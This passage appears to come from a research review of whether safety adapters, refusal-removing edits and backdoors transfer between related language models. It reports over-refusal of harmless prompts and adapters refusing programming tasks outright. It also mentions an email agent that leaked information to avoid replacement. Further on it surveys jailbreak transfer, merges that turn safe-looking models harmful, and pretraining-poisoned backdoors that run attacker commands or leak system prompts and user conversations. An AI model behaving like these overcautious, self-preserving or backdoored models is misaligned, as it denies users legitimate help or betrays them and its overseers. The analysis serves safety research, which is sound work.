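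y = Wx + γ(v_reg · x)v_sig

The vector v_reg picks out one direction in the layer's input, and v_sig is the correction the adapter adds to the output. The adapter is a rank-one LoRA with an extra factor, γ, that scales it for each prompt. Lyu and colleagues set γ to the larger of the prompt's similarity to the concept, as measured by a text encoder, and the share of the concept's tokens that appear in the prompt. A prompt that names Van Gogh therefore switches the Van Gogh adapter fully on, while a prompt about Picasso leaves it mostly off.

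This design makes transfer easier because the factor γ depends on the words of the prompt and not on the image model's weights. Switching to a new image model therefore doesn't change when the correction applies, and only the correction has to transfer.

Lyu and colleagues trained their adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attached them, with no further training, to version 1.5 and to three popular community models, Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8. In their sample images from the new models, the targeted concepts disappear while other content stays much the same. Their detailed measurements are for the original model, where a detector found 85.3% fewer exposed body parts across 4,703 risky prompts when the nudity adapter was attached. It is harder to judge from samples how much of that effect remains on the community models.

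Reuse was attractive partly because erasing a concept was slow. Lyu and colleagues needed 1.2 hours of processor time per concept, but only once for all models, while the rival methods had to repeat their training for each model. Newer methods are faster, which weakens the case for reuse. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates an edit directly from a model's weights and can erase 100 celebrities in five seconds. A face detector recognised the erased celebrities in 6% of images, down from 90%, and still recognised 86% of the others. Li and colleagues also applied the method to DreamShaper and Realistic Vision. The edit is recalculated for each model, so it doesn't have to transfer between them.

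### Between Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1

Developers can't redo a language model's post-training as quickly, so they may want to reuse it when a new version of the base model comes out. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* describes a test of this on two versions of Llama 8B. The researchers computed the weight change from base to Instruct in each version and added it to the other version's base. They call transfer from the old version to the new one "recycling" and the reverse "backporting".

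The table gives the effect of each change on its own base and on the other one, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Test | 3.0's change on 3.0 | 3.0's change on 3.1 | 3.1's change on 3.1 | 3.1's change on 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | +25.5 | +23.2 | +29.9 | +27.2 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | +11.5 | +10.6 | +31.0 | +27.4 |
| School science (ARC) | +2.7 | +3.7 | +4.6 | +3.3 |
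| Advanced science (GPQA) | +9.2 | +10.7 | +9.4 | +3.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −1.8 | −1.7 | +6.1 | +3.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | +42.1 | +46.9 | +44.1 | +42.1 |

The effect on instruction-following transferred almost perfectly in both directions, and about nine tenths of the effect on maths carried over. The effects on science and general knowledge transferred well from 3.0 to 3.1 but less well from 3.1 to 3.0, where only 38% of the effect on GPQA remained.

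A transferred change also carries over only what the model learned in the older training. With the changes from Llama 3.0's post-training, the Llama 3.1 base scored 29.9% on competition maths, close to the 28.8% of Llama 3.0 Instruct and far below the 50.3% of Llama 3.1 Instruct. If refusals transfer in the same way, an old safety update on a new base would give the old version's level of safety.

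However, none of the six tests measures refusals, and the rise in instruction-following could be good or bad for safety, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully may also follow harmful ones. The experiment is also a fairly easy case because the two bases were already very similar, scoring within two points of each other on every test.

In a second experiment with a harder target, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added each of these changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct, which had been through Meta's newer post-training. On a knowledge test in each language, accuracy rose from 27.6% to 32.3% for Malagasy and from 27.7% to 43.2% for Turkish, but fell from 33.0% to 32.3% for Sinhala. Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned 3.0 model, so the older change could add little.

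### When the checkpoints are too far apart

The clearest failures came from the maths experiment described earlier, which used checkpoints of Ai2's seven-billion-weight OLMo 2. Pretraining had two stages, a long one on general web text and a short one on better web data and specialised science and maths material. The last checkpoint solved 65.5% of the school maths problems before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning it directly raised this to 75.5%.

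Adding the weight change from a checkpoint midway through the second stage worked even better, giving 77.1% accuracy. The change from the end of the first stage gave 70.3%. Changes from earlier in the first stage cut accuracy sharply, to 17.3% with the one made at 600,000 steps and 19.6% with the one made at 300,000. An update that improves one checkpoint's maths can therefore remove most of a later checkpoint's maths ability.

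Changes from late checkpoints had almost no effect on early ones. The earliest checkpoint scored 13.2% on its own and about 12% with either second-stage change, although fine-tuning it directly raised its score to 45.1%.

Besides closeness, *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* offers a second explanation, that stronger models make better use of a transferred change. The two explanations are hard to separate in this experiment because the two strongest checkpoints were also only 6,000 training steps apart, while the first three were about 300,000 steps apart. Closeness better explains the damage, since the early changes harmed the strongest checkpoint most.

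Further training easily repaired the damage. When the researchers fine-tuned the last checkpoint after adding the earliest change, its accuracy rose from 19.6% to 78.6%, higher than with direct fine-tuning alone. This is useful for maths, but a safety adapter is meant to save the developer from retraining, so having to fine-tune again removes much of its appeal.

Low-rank adapters can also remain useful after their base model is trained further. *PortLLM* (2024) attached adapters for seven ordinary tasks to Mistral-7B after further training had updated all of its weights. The updated model performed between 1.7% and 20.7% better with the adapters than without them. Measuring how much benefit the adapters lost would require a comparison with adapters trained directly on the updated model.

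### Constitutional adapters

Lowet and Kurzeja's work on constitutional adapters is the most detailed test with safety as the goal. As described earlier, they trained the adapters on a base model and attached them unchanged to the Instruct version. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) calls the same operation "grafting" and uses it to give models beliefs from synthetic documents.

Lowet and Kurzeja first trained on harmful requests, contrasting refusals with successful jailbreaks. The results generalised poorly to jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They then switched to examples of good conduct in general, with no jailbreaks or harmful requests.

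Claude Opus 5 wrote the examples based on Anthropic's constitution, a published set of principles about 34,000 tokens long. The corpus has about 2,000 advice conversations and 16,300 stories. In a typical conversation, the user has a reasonable goal but could reach it faster by breaking a rule or getting around somebody's oversight, and the assistant gives principled advice. The stories show an AI character behaving in line with the constitution.

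The control corpus, based on the handbook on careful work, is about the same size. Its conversations cover everyday matters such as gardening and planning a trip. Lowet and Kurzeja also removed stock phrases that were much more common in one corpus than in the other, so that the two would differ mainly in content.

They trained one adapter on each corpus, starting from identical values, and subtracted the control from the constitution adapter:

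ΔW = B_C A_C − B_K A_K

Here C stands for the constitution and K for the control. The aim is to cancel whatever both adapters learned from Claude's writing style and the document format, leaving the part that concerns values. Each adapter has rank 4, so the difference has rank 8. It can be stored as a single adapter by placing the matrices side by side:

ΔW = [B_C  −B_K] [A_C ; A_K]

The semicolon means A_C is stacked on top of A_K. The model then uses W + αΔW, where α sets the strength and is normally 1. For Qwen3.5-4B, the difference adapter has about 426,000 parameters, roughly one for every 11,000 in the model.

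### What the adapters gained and cost

The table shows results for the Instruct version of Qwen3.5-4B, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. The first row combines two attacks that adapt to the model's replies over a long conversation. The second row covers an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites a single request. The third row shows how often the model, acting as an email agent at a fictional company, leaked information to serve its goal or avoid replacement.

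| Measure | No adapter | Control | Constitution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 97% | 94% | 83% | 67% |
| Rewriting attacks that succeeded | 44% | 99% | 19% | 3% |
| Leaks by the email agent | 39% | 41% | 2% | 3% |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 5% | 9% | 22% | 24% |
| Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench-Hard | 76% | 59% | 80% | 85% |
| Programming tasks passed | 46% | 39% | 21% | 25% |
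| Tool-use tasks passed | 78% | 69% | 61% | 64% |

Against multi-turn attacks, the constitution adapter improved the defence by about 15 percentage points and the difference adapter by 30. A system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests improved it by only 4 points, and adding the refusal direction to the activations by about 8. Even with the difference adapter, two thirds of the attacks succeeded.

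The adapters also stayed effective in longer conversations than system prompts did. Lowet and Kurzeja put up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the system prompt and a jailbreak. The system prompts lost their effect and eventually did worse than no prompt, while the adapters kept working. An adapter acts on every token, whereas a model may attend less to an instruction far back in its input.

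The difference methods and refusal steering also caused over-refusal, raising refusals by 10 to 18 points across the two sets of harmless prompts. For the difference adapter in the table, the average rise was 14 points, but over-refusal varied widely between training runs. The run with the strongest defence against multi-turn attacks, a gain of 41 points, also refused about 40% of the XSTest prompts. The other two runs gained 24 and 25 points and refused 21% and 12%, respectively.

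Extra caution explains only part of the benefit. Lowet and Kurzeja found that the difference adapter gave a better combination of multi-turn defence and helpfulness than refusal steering at every strength α they tested. A company running the model could also raise α only for users who keep attempting jailbreaks, which would spare other users most of the extra refusals.

The loss of ability is harder to avoid. The difference adapter cut the pass rate on programming tasks by 21 points, close to half of the model's original rate, and on tool use by 14 points. General knowledge fell by about 4 points and school maths by about 2. The losses in coding and tool use would rule out this version for a coding assistant, though Lowet and Kurzeja describe them as moderate. A related method that adjusts activations instead of weights lost only 6 to 10 points on programming but protected less consistently.

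### Would training on the Instruct model have worked better?

Lowet and Kurzeja also trained adapters directly on the Instruct versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama, to find out how much effectiveness adapters lost when moved from base to Instruct. This comparison is the third condition of the fair test described earlier, and few studies of transferred safety changes include it.

The two sets of adapters performed similarly against single-prompt attacks and attacks that make many separate attempts, and neither had a consistent advantage on tests of misaligned behaviour. But the transferred adapters often did less damage to the model's abilities. On Qwen, difference adapters trained on the Instruct version frequently refused programming tasks outright, while the transferred ones more often complied.

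The directly trained adapters did better than transferred ones against multi-turn attacks, especially on Qwen. Constitutional adapters have their largest advantage over other defences on these attacks, so transferring them does lose some of their benefit.

Lowet and Kurzeja's result is surprisingly good given how much training separates the two checkpoints. Qwen's developers have not published their full training recipe, but their model card describes extensive reinforcement learning. This training may have moved the weights mostly in directions that interact little with the adapter. Lowet and Kurzeja did not measure how far the weights moved, so their result doesn't show how much post-training an adapter can tolerate.

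The tests covered four model families, none with more than eight billion parameters. The effects were somewhat smaller and more variable in Llama, Gemma and Nemotron, and each adapter for these families was trained only once. Nemotron had no public base checkpoint, so its adapters were trained on the chat model and its results are not evidence about transfer.

They also did not test attacks that use knowledge of the adapter's weights to defeat it. Their method is for a company that runs the model on its own servers and decides which adapters are active. Someone who downloads the model and the adapter separately can leave the adapter off.

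### A harmless adapter that weakened safety

The control adapter shows that transferring an adapter can weaken a model's safety even when the training documents contained no harmful material. Lowet and Kurzeja trained it on the base model, and attaching it to the Instruct model raised the success of the rewriting attack from 44% to 99%. It also made three of the four fixed jailbreaks more effective, the exception being the past-tense requests mentioned earlier.

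The control adapter weakened the model's defences even when Lowet and Kurzeja applied it in reverse, with α = −1. If it had learned the opposite of refusal, reversing it should have strengthened them. This result is evidence against the explanation that subtracting the control adapter improves safety simply by adding refusal back.

This result also goes beyond the first-order argument, which predicts that reversing a small change reverses its effect:

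∇m · (−Δ) = −(∇m · Δ)

When both directions reduce safety, most of the change must come from curvature. The Instruct model apparently sits near a peak of safety along this line. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that training on synthetic documents pushes the model away from its usual kind of text and reduces safety as a side effect. The constitution adapter would have the same side effect, partly hidden by the benefit of its content. This would explain why subtracting the control helped against multi-turn attacks even though the reversed control was harmful on its own.

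## Does what removes refusals in one model also work on its siblings?

If a refusal-removing change worked on every descendant of a popular model, one published file could remove the safeguards from all of them. There is very little direct evidence on whether such files transfer. Nobody appears to have published a test that attaches one model's refusal-removing adapter unchanged to a sibling and measures refusals in both.

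Du and colleagues came closest to testing this when they removed Tülu's refusal direction from Meta's Instruct version, which cut refusals by about two thirds as much as removing Instruct's own direction did. But they changed the model's activations, not its weights. Arditi and colleagues showed that a weight edit can have the same effect, but that edit depends on the weights of the model it is made for. Copying Tülu's edit to Instruct would subtract what Tülu's weights write along the direction, so any difference between the two models' weights there would remain.

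Lowet and Kurzeja trained their control adapter on a base model, and applying it to a related model badly weakened that model's defences against one attack. But they had not designed the adapter to remove refusals, and the base model had few to lose, so there is no effect on the first model to compare with the effect on the second. In *LoRATK* (2024), adapters trained on the Llama 2 base still worked to some extent on Llama 2 Chat. Those adapters taught maths and coding, some with hidden backdoors, and none targeted refusals.

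A convincing test of transfer would need several runs. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, removed refusals from two small Qwen models by several published methods, then repeated each edit with a different random seed. The share of harmful requests that the edited model still refused changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. A researcher who made one edit and tried it once on a sibling could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the transfer.

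The remaining evidence is indirect, and some of it is much more relevant than the rest.

| Evidence | What passes between the models | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Safety vectors that reverse a harmful change | The harmful weight change with its sign flipped | Moderate, because nobody tested the harmful direction on the siblings |
| Merges that include an unsafe model | A diluted weight change, mixed with others | Weak to moderate |
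| Jailbreak prompts that work on several relatives | Only text | Weak |

### The inference from reversed signs

RESTA makes its safety vector by reversing a harmful weight change. Bhardwaj and colleagues weakened the safety of a copy of Llama 2 Chat, then subtracted half of the resulting weight change from fine-tuned siblings. Across five LoRA fine-tunes, this lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 33.6% to 13.2%. The weight change therefore affects something these siblings still share with the model it was made on.

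It is tempting to conclude that adding H to the siblings would remove their refusals just as effectively. Let f(t) be the rate of harmful answers from a sibling with weights θ_tuned + tH. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured f(0) and f(−½), whereas an attacker would care about f(½) or f(1). If f were a straight line, the fall of 20.4 points at −½ would imply an equal rise at ½, to 54%. But if f curves, so that f(t) ≈ f(0) + at + ½bt², the effects of adding and subtracting the change add up to

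[f(t) − f(0)] + [f(−t) − f(0)] ≈ bt²

They are equal and opposite only if b is zero. For the control adapter, b was clearly not zero, since the adapter weakened the Instruct model with either sign.

The measured effect also depends on the sibling's initial rate of harmful answers. RESTA repaired siblings that fine-tuning had already damaged, but an attacker may be more interested in an intact one. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and that half of H moves the score z by 2 in either direction (an invented figure). A damaged sibling that starts at 33.6% would fall to 6% or rise to 79%. An intact one that starts at 2.2%, the rate for the original chat model, would rise only to 14%. These are changes of 27, 45 and 12 points, though z moves by the same amount each time.

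A third problem is that a model can have more than one way of refusing. Adding one may be enough to make the model refuse, but removing one may leave others in place. Du and colleagues saw this when they added the base model's refusal direction to Tülu's first-stage checkpoint and, in a separate test, removed it.

The shape of the safety basin could make the harmful direction more or less effective than RESTA's results suggest. Llama 2 Chat quickly becomes unsafe along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, which favours the attacker, but a sibling well inside the flat part of the basin can change somewhat before it becomes unsafe. LSSF's results are even weaker evidence about the full harmful change, because LSSF adds only a filtered part of the safety vector.

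On balance, a harmful change probably does weaken lightly fine-tuned siblings. How much of its effect it retains is unknown.

### Merging with an unsafe model

People who merge models sometimes transfer harmful changes without meaning to. Suppose one model is θ + U, where U made it unsafe, and its sibling is θ + S, where S includes safety training. An equal merge is

θ + ½U + ½S

Compared with the safe sibling, the merged model has gained half of U and lost half of S. If the merged model is unsafe, U may have worked on the sibling, or merging may have diluted the sibling's own safety training.

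Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model merging and safety alignment: one bad model spoils the bunch*, tested several popular merging methods and found that they pass on misalignment along with expertise. This is evidence that harmful behaviour can survive merging with a sibling's weights, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Merging a model that rarely refuses jailbreaks with one that usually does can still produce a model that refuses most of them. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small Gemma chat model. They trained one to grade medical prompts by how harmful they were, after which its refusal rate on jailbreak attempts fell from 28.7% to 0.8%. They trained the other to refuse jailbreaks, and it refused 88.0%. They then merged the two in equal parts using four standard methods,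 and the merged models refused between 81% and 85%.

The refusing model dominated the merge largely because its weight change was four to five times as large as the grading model's in each layer. It was trained on about 262,000 examples, and the grading model on about 9,000. When both were trained on about 9,000, the merged models refused between 29% and 69% of the time. But the refusing model trained on less data was also weaker on its own, refusing 77% of the time, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the size of the weight change. The two weight changes hardly conflicted in direction, with a cosine of 0.011.

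These results suggest that in a merge, a large refusal-removing change could override a sibling's safety training, while a small one could lose its effect. But the grading model is an imperfect stand-in for a harmful model. It had learned to answer with a grade, so a response that wasn't a refusal didn't necessarily help anyone do harm.

Merging a model with its own ancestor is simpler to interpret because it dilutes only one change. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from reduces the loss of safety. In the opposite direction, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixes base weights back into the Instruct versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model, which removes part of their post-training. Safety scores on a test of toxic text fell and settled around the base models'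 level, while scores for hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* calls the base model a "safety floor" and argues that such a merge can't be less safe than the base, which is already public. The measurements fit this, but the argument isn't conclusive, because a base model often fails to follow instructions. A merge that kept the ability to follow them but lost the refusals could be more useful to someone with harmful aims than either of the models it combines.

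### Merges of safe models

If every parent is safe, an ordinary merge usually stays safe on plain harmful requests. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models separately on each of five harmless datasets covering general instructions, coding and maths. They then merged each model's fine-tunes in pairs. In their main results, the merges gave harmful answers to 0.0% of plain harmful requests. A second table gives averages of up to 0.04 without units, so the average rate was at most 4%.

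That finding doesn't cover models that someone has deliberately altered. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes an attack in which altered models score about as well as unmodified ones on safety tests until a user merges them. Merging raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.9% to as much as 85.4%. Testing each parent model separately would miss the attack, because two weight changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together if they interact strongly. The same interaction determines whether any change transfers.

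Plain requests are also an easy test to pass. Song and Zheng warn that merged models may be easier to jailbreak than directly trained ones, and Zhe and colleagues' attack, described below, succeeded on most of their merges.

### Prompts that work across a family

Jailbreak prompts offer separate evidence on whether related models share weaknesses. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who can download a released chat model but has no access to the private versions that companies have fine-tuned from it. They fine-tuned each of eight released chat models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, on the five datasets that Zhe and colleagues later used. The fine-tuned models still refused nearly all harmful requests made without a jailbreak prompt.

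Tan and colleagues used an existing automatic method to write jailbreak prompts against each source model, then tried the prompts on the fine-tunes of every source. Prompts written against a fine-tune's own source worked significantly better than prompts written against unrelated sources, but still succeeded only 9% to 40% of the time, depending on the source. A prompt counted as a success only if it worked on both the source and the fine-tune, so failures on the source itself also lowered these rates.

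The researchers then tested whether the source model's activations could show which prompts would still work after fine-tuning. A simple classifier given only the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat could predict whether a prompt would work on a fine-tune not used to train the classifier, with an accuracy of about 75% or more in the deeper layers. They used this signal to design a new attack, which they developed on other fine-tunes of the same source. Across the eight source models, its average success rate ranged from 63% to 89%.

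The attack also worked on models adapted in other ways. It succeeded 66% to 85% of the time on LoRA fine-tunes. Further training on human preferences lowered its success rate to between 54% and 76%.

Tan and colleagues tested how much the shared source mattered by trying the new prompts on fine-tunes of different source models. Success was usually highest when the source matched, but it exceeded 60% for many mismatched pairs. Prompts written against Qwen 7B worked better on fine-tunes of DeepSeek 7B than on fine-tunes of Qwen 7B. A shared source therefore helps this attack, but much of the attack's success comes from weaknesses that unrelated models have in common.

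### A defence that changes the starting weights

Tan and colleagues propose a defence for companies that keep their fine-tuned models private. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly reorders the hidden units in some of the source model's layers and rescales parts of its attention mechanism. It makes compensating changes elsewhere so the model still computes exactly the same function. It then fine-tunes this altered copy.

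The table gives success rates for the four source models used to test the defence. The third column shows the lowest rate any of six existing defences achieved for each model.

| Source model | No defence | Best existing defence | Secret transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.6% | 54.6% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8% | 60.6% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 89.0% | 66.8% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 67.2% | 47.4% | 23.4% |

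Performance on the intended tasks did not noticeably drop. An attacker could try to guess the secret transformation and practise on a copy, but ten random guesses per model raised the best success rate to an average of only 29.9% across three models.

It is unclear why the defence works, but the benefit presumably comes from the rescaling, which changes how much a training step of a given size affects each part of the calculation. Before fine-tuning, the disguised model behaves exactly like the original, so every jailbreak prompt works on it just as well. Reordering the units shouldn't help after fine-tuning, because standard training would produce the same fine-tuned model with its units in the new order. Testing the reordering and rescaling separately would settle which one helps.

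The defence depends on keeping the transformation secret. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the protected model's weights could work out an approximate version of it, so the defence offers little protection to a developer who releases those weights.

### Similar models share jailbreaks

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied prompt transfer on a larger scale. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and used another language model to score how helpful and harmful each answer was.

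They measured the similarity between two models using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly. The score is the number of neighbour pairs in both models' lists divided by the number in either. Two models that shared half of every list would score 50/150, or about 0.33.

To measure transfer, the researchers tested how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another. They used AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Twenty models give 380 pairs if each direction counts separately, and they averaged the two directions.

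No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also transferred well, so similarity looks sufficient but not necessary for good transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion weights.

Angell and colleagues also tested whether similarity causes transfer. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests, mixing in some of the imitator's own refusals to preserve its safety training. The two models became more similar, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more effective on the model it imitated.

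### Does the weakness come from the shared source?

Zhe and colleagues tested whether merged models inherit weaknesses from their source. They searched for text that, when added to a harmful request, would get a whole family of merges to comply. They merged three of the five fine-tunes to develop the attack and the other two to test it, and repeated this for all ten possible test pairs. Average success ranged from 61% for Llama 2 13B to 89% for DeepSeek 7B. For Llama 2 7B, it stayed between 58% and 68% across six methods of building the test merges.

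The attack was much less effective on merges from a different source model. Zhe and colleagues conclude that it exploits weaknesses tied to the shared source, and the comparison supports this conclusion. This dependence looks stronger here than in Tan and colleagues' experiments, where success rates were still high for many mismatched pairs. The two attacks are similar, but Zhe and colleagues developed theirs on merges, so the results aren't directly comparable.

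Their further claim that merging itself creates the weakness is less convincing. They base it on the attack's lower success on individual fine-tunes, between 27% and 51%, but they developed the attack on merges, so it may simply fit merges better. Ordinary fine-tunes are evidently vulnerable too, since Tan and colleagues' attack, developed on individual fine-tunes, averaged at least 63% success for every source model on fine-tunes made with the same datasets and training settings.

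### Why prompt transfer does not establish adapter transfer

Whether a refusal-removing adapter transfers between models depends on how their weights are arranged as well as on what they compute. Shuffling a model's hidden units and rearranging its weights to match produces a copy that computes the same function, so every jailbreak prompt works equally well on both. But an adapter made for the original would adjust the wrong units in the copy and would probably fail.

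Angell and colleagues' similarity measure has the same limitation. It compares which prompts lie close together, so shuffling or rotating all of a model's activations leaves the score unchanged. Two models could score a perfect 1 even if no adapter worked on both. Their imitation experiment also increased prompt transfer between models from different families, even though those models don't share starting weights.

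An adapter that removes refusals might also work on a sibling model where a jailbreak prompt fails. Jailbreak prompts can depend on fine details of a model's weights, and Peng and colleagues found that small random changes to the weights stopped many of them from working. An adapter that changes a broad internal signal might still work after such changes.

The prompt results still give an attacker slight reason to expect an adapter to transfer between siblings. They suggest that light fine-tuning leaves much of the source model's handling of harmful requests intact, and an adapter would need that too. Siblings also inherit the order of their units from the base model, unless a developer has deliberately changed it.

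### What removing refusals costs in capability

Removing a model's refusals is of little use to an attacker if it also wrecks the model. Young's study, the broadest measurement of this damage, covers ten models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families and 42 edited versions of them, all made without ordinary fine-tuning. The average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points.

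Some of these edits reduced capability only slightly because they removed few refusals. On 972 harmful prompts, the edited models still refused between 0.6% and 90.1%, with an average of 31.5%. But thorough removal can also leave capability almost unchanged. Young tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four of them refused less than Young's best version of the same model while keeping average capability within a point of the original. A modified version of one method, however, lowered average capability by 21.4 points in a Gemma model and 8.1 in an OLMo model.

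Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, may be easier to damage. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes removing a refusal direction from four of them and testing them on competition maths, advanced science and hard reasoning puzzles. The edited models did worse in all but two comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of their original score. A model that had scored 50% would fall to between 35% and 47.5%, a larger drop than most in Young's study. The tests were harder than Young's, and the researchers took the direction from the models' written reasoning, so the type of model may not be the only cause.

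Removing refusals doesn't necessarily make a model better at the tasks it used to refuse. Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, tested small models on legitimate computer security work, such as finding and repairing flaws in code. Removing one refusal direction raised the average security score only from 0.46 to 0.50, while compliance with harmful requests outside that work rose from 0.10 to 0.47. Training an adapter on the security tasks raised the score to 0.87, with harmful compliance at 0.13. Lack of skill was therefore a bigger obstacle than refusals. The compliance rates are rough because the test had only ten harmful prompts.

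All of these side effects come from changes applied to the same model they were made on. Moving a change to a sibling could do more damage, because it might disrupt abilities that the sibling has learned since the two models diverged, as changes from early checkpoints did in the OLMo maths experiment. An attacker who attached an old refusal-removing adapter to a heavily retrained sibling could get a model that complies with every request but gives poor answers.

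## Do backdoors spread from a base model or adapter to related models?

Somebody who removes a model's refusals can see at once whether the change worked, but a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. People can therefore pass on a backdoor without knowing it, by building on a poisoned base model, attaching an infected adapter, or merging an infected model with clean ones.

The backdoor meets a different obstacle on each route. Let θ be the clean base weights, P a developer's post-training, and b the part of the weights that carries the backdoor. The final weights are

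- θ + b + P′ for a poisoned base;
- θ + P + b for an infected adapter;
- θ + w(T₁ + b) + (1 − w)T₂ for a merge.

If the base is poisoned, post-training starts from weights that already contain the backdoor b. This may change the post-training update from P to P′, and post-training may also weaken or remove b. An infected adapter is added after post-training, but its maker may have fitted b to weights that did not include P. Merging two models with task vectors T₁ and T₂ shrinks b to a fraction w of its size.

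### Inheriting a backdoor from the base model

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early result, showed that backdoors trained into language models can survive safety training on clean data. Users of a released model usually train it further for other purposes, often several times, and more recent work tests whether backdoors survive that too.

Many backdoors weaken when a model is fine-tuned further. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They then fine-tuned the models in two rounds, first on clean examples of the task that the backdoor targeted and then on tasks from other fields. Existing types of backdoor became 50% to 70% less effective. A backdoor that the researchers designed to last persisted at a rate of over 99%.

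Their explanation relies on the first-order argument. If the gradients of the backdoor's loss and the clean task's loss point in similar directions, each clean training step also strengthens the backdoor. In a model that judged the sentiment of short texts, an existing type of backdoor had a cosine of 0.20 between the two gradients, and clean fine-tuning cut its attack success from 100% to 70%. The new backdoor had a cosine of 0.60, and its success stayed at 100%.

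This explanation is incomplete. A cosine of 0.20 is still positive, so clean training should have strengthened the existing backdoor slightly instead of weakening it. Cui and colleagues measured the gradients with respect to the final layer's activations, not the weights, which may account for the mismatch. They also found that training methods meant to stop a model from forgetting old skills tend to preserve backdoors.

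A backdoor can partly survive training on an unrelated task. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors triggered by the length of the input, regardless of its words. In one version, the model reveals its system prompt once the input passes a threshold length. Before further training, it leaked every realistic system prompt in the test when the input was a few tokens past the threshold. After the researchers fine-tuned it to sort news articles by topic, the leak still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of the news correctly, against 91.68% for a clean model fine-tuned on the same task, so its accuracy would have given its owner no reason to suspect a backdoor.

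A backdoor triggered by conversation length doesn't need an attacker to be present, because a user can set it off just by continuing to talk. In another test, such a backdoor made the model draft an email containing the user's conversation. It did this correctly in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and 75% of those over 700, although only 32 conversations were that long.

### A backdoor from pretraining

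In those experiments, the backdoor was added after pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, introduced one during pretraining. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of it in the main experiments. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

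The backdoor makes the agent run an attacker's command when the trigger is present. The researchers tried two triggers. One was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily occur in a real user's request. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The table shows attack success after all three stages, for the stronger of two kinds of poisoning.

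| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are not comparable with most others in this field, because they count a prompt as a success if any one of 32 attempts produces the command. If each attempt works with probability q, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)³²

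If every prompt has the same chance q of success on each attempt, a score of 92.7% over 32 attempts requires a q of only about 8%, and 51.9% requires about 2%. The average success rate for a single attempt could be higher if some prompts nearly always work and others never do. Measuring success over 32 attempts is still reasonable for an agent that meets the trigger many times, since an attacker may need only one success.

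The backdoor survived clean post-training in the largest model. With the file-path trigger, its success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low straight after pretraining because the base model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests, and it rose once supervised fine-tuning taught the model that format. A developer who tested the base model with the right trigger might therefore find little sign of the backdoor, even though models trained from that base would run the command.

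The trigger also worked beyond the examples in the poisoned text. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model ran the command on 92.0% of prompts with unfamiliar file paths, compared with 92.2% of prompts with paths from its training data. A list of known triggers would therefore miss many inputs that activate this backdoor.

Attack success rose with model size in every configuration, but the largest model had four billion weights, which is small by current standards, and three sizes are too few to predict what would happen in a much larger model. Hu and colleagues also note that their pipeline left out the stage of high-quality data that many developers now add late in pretraining. In a single run with one two-hundredth as much poison, the largest model still ran the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string, compared with 20.0% in the matching run with the usual amount. All the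 descendants came from one post-training recipe, so the results show that a backdoor can reach a descendant, but not how much its strength varies among siblings.

### Moving an infected adapter

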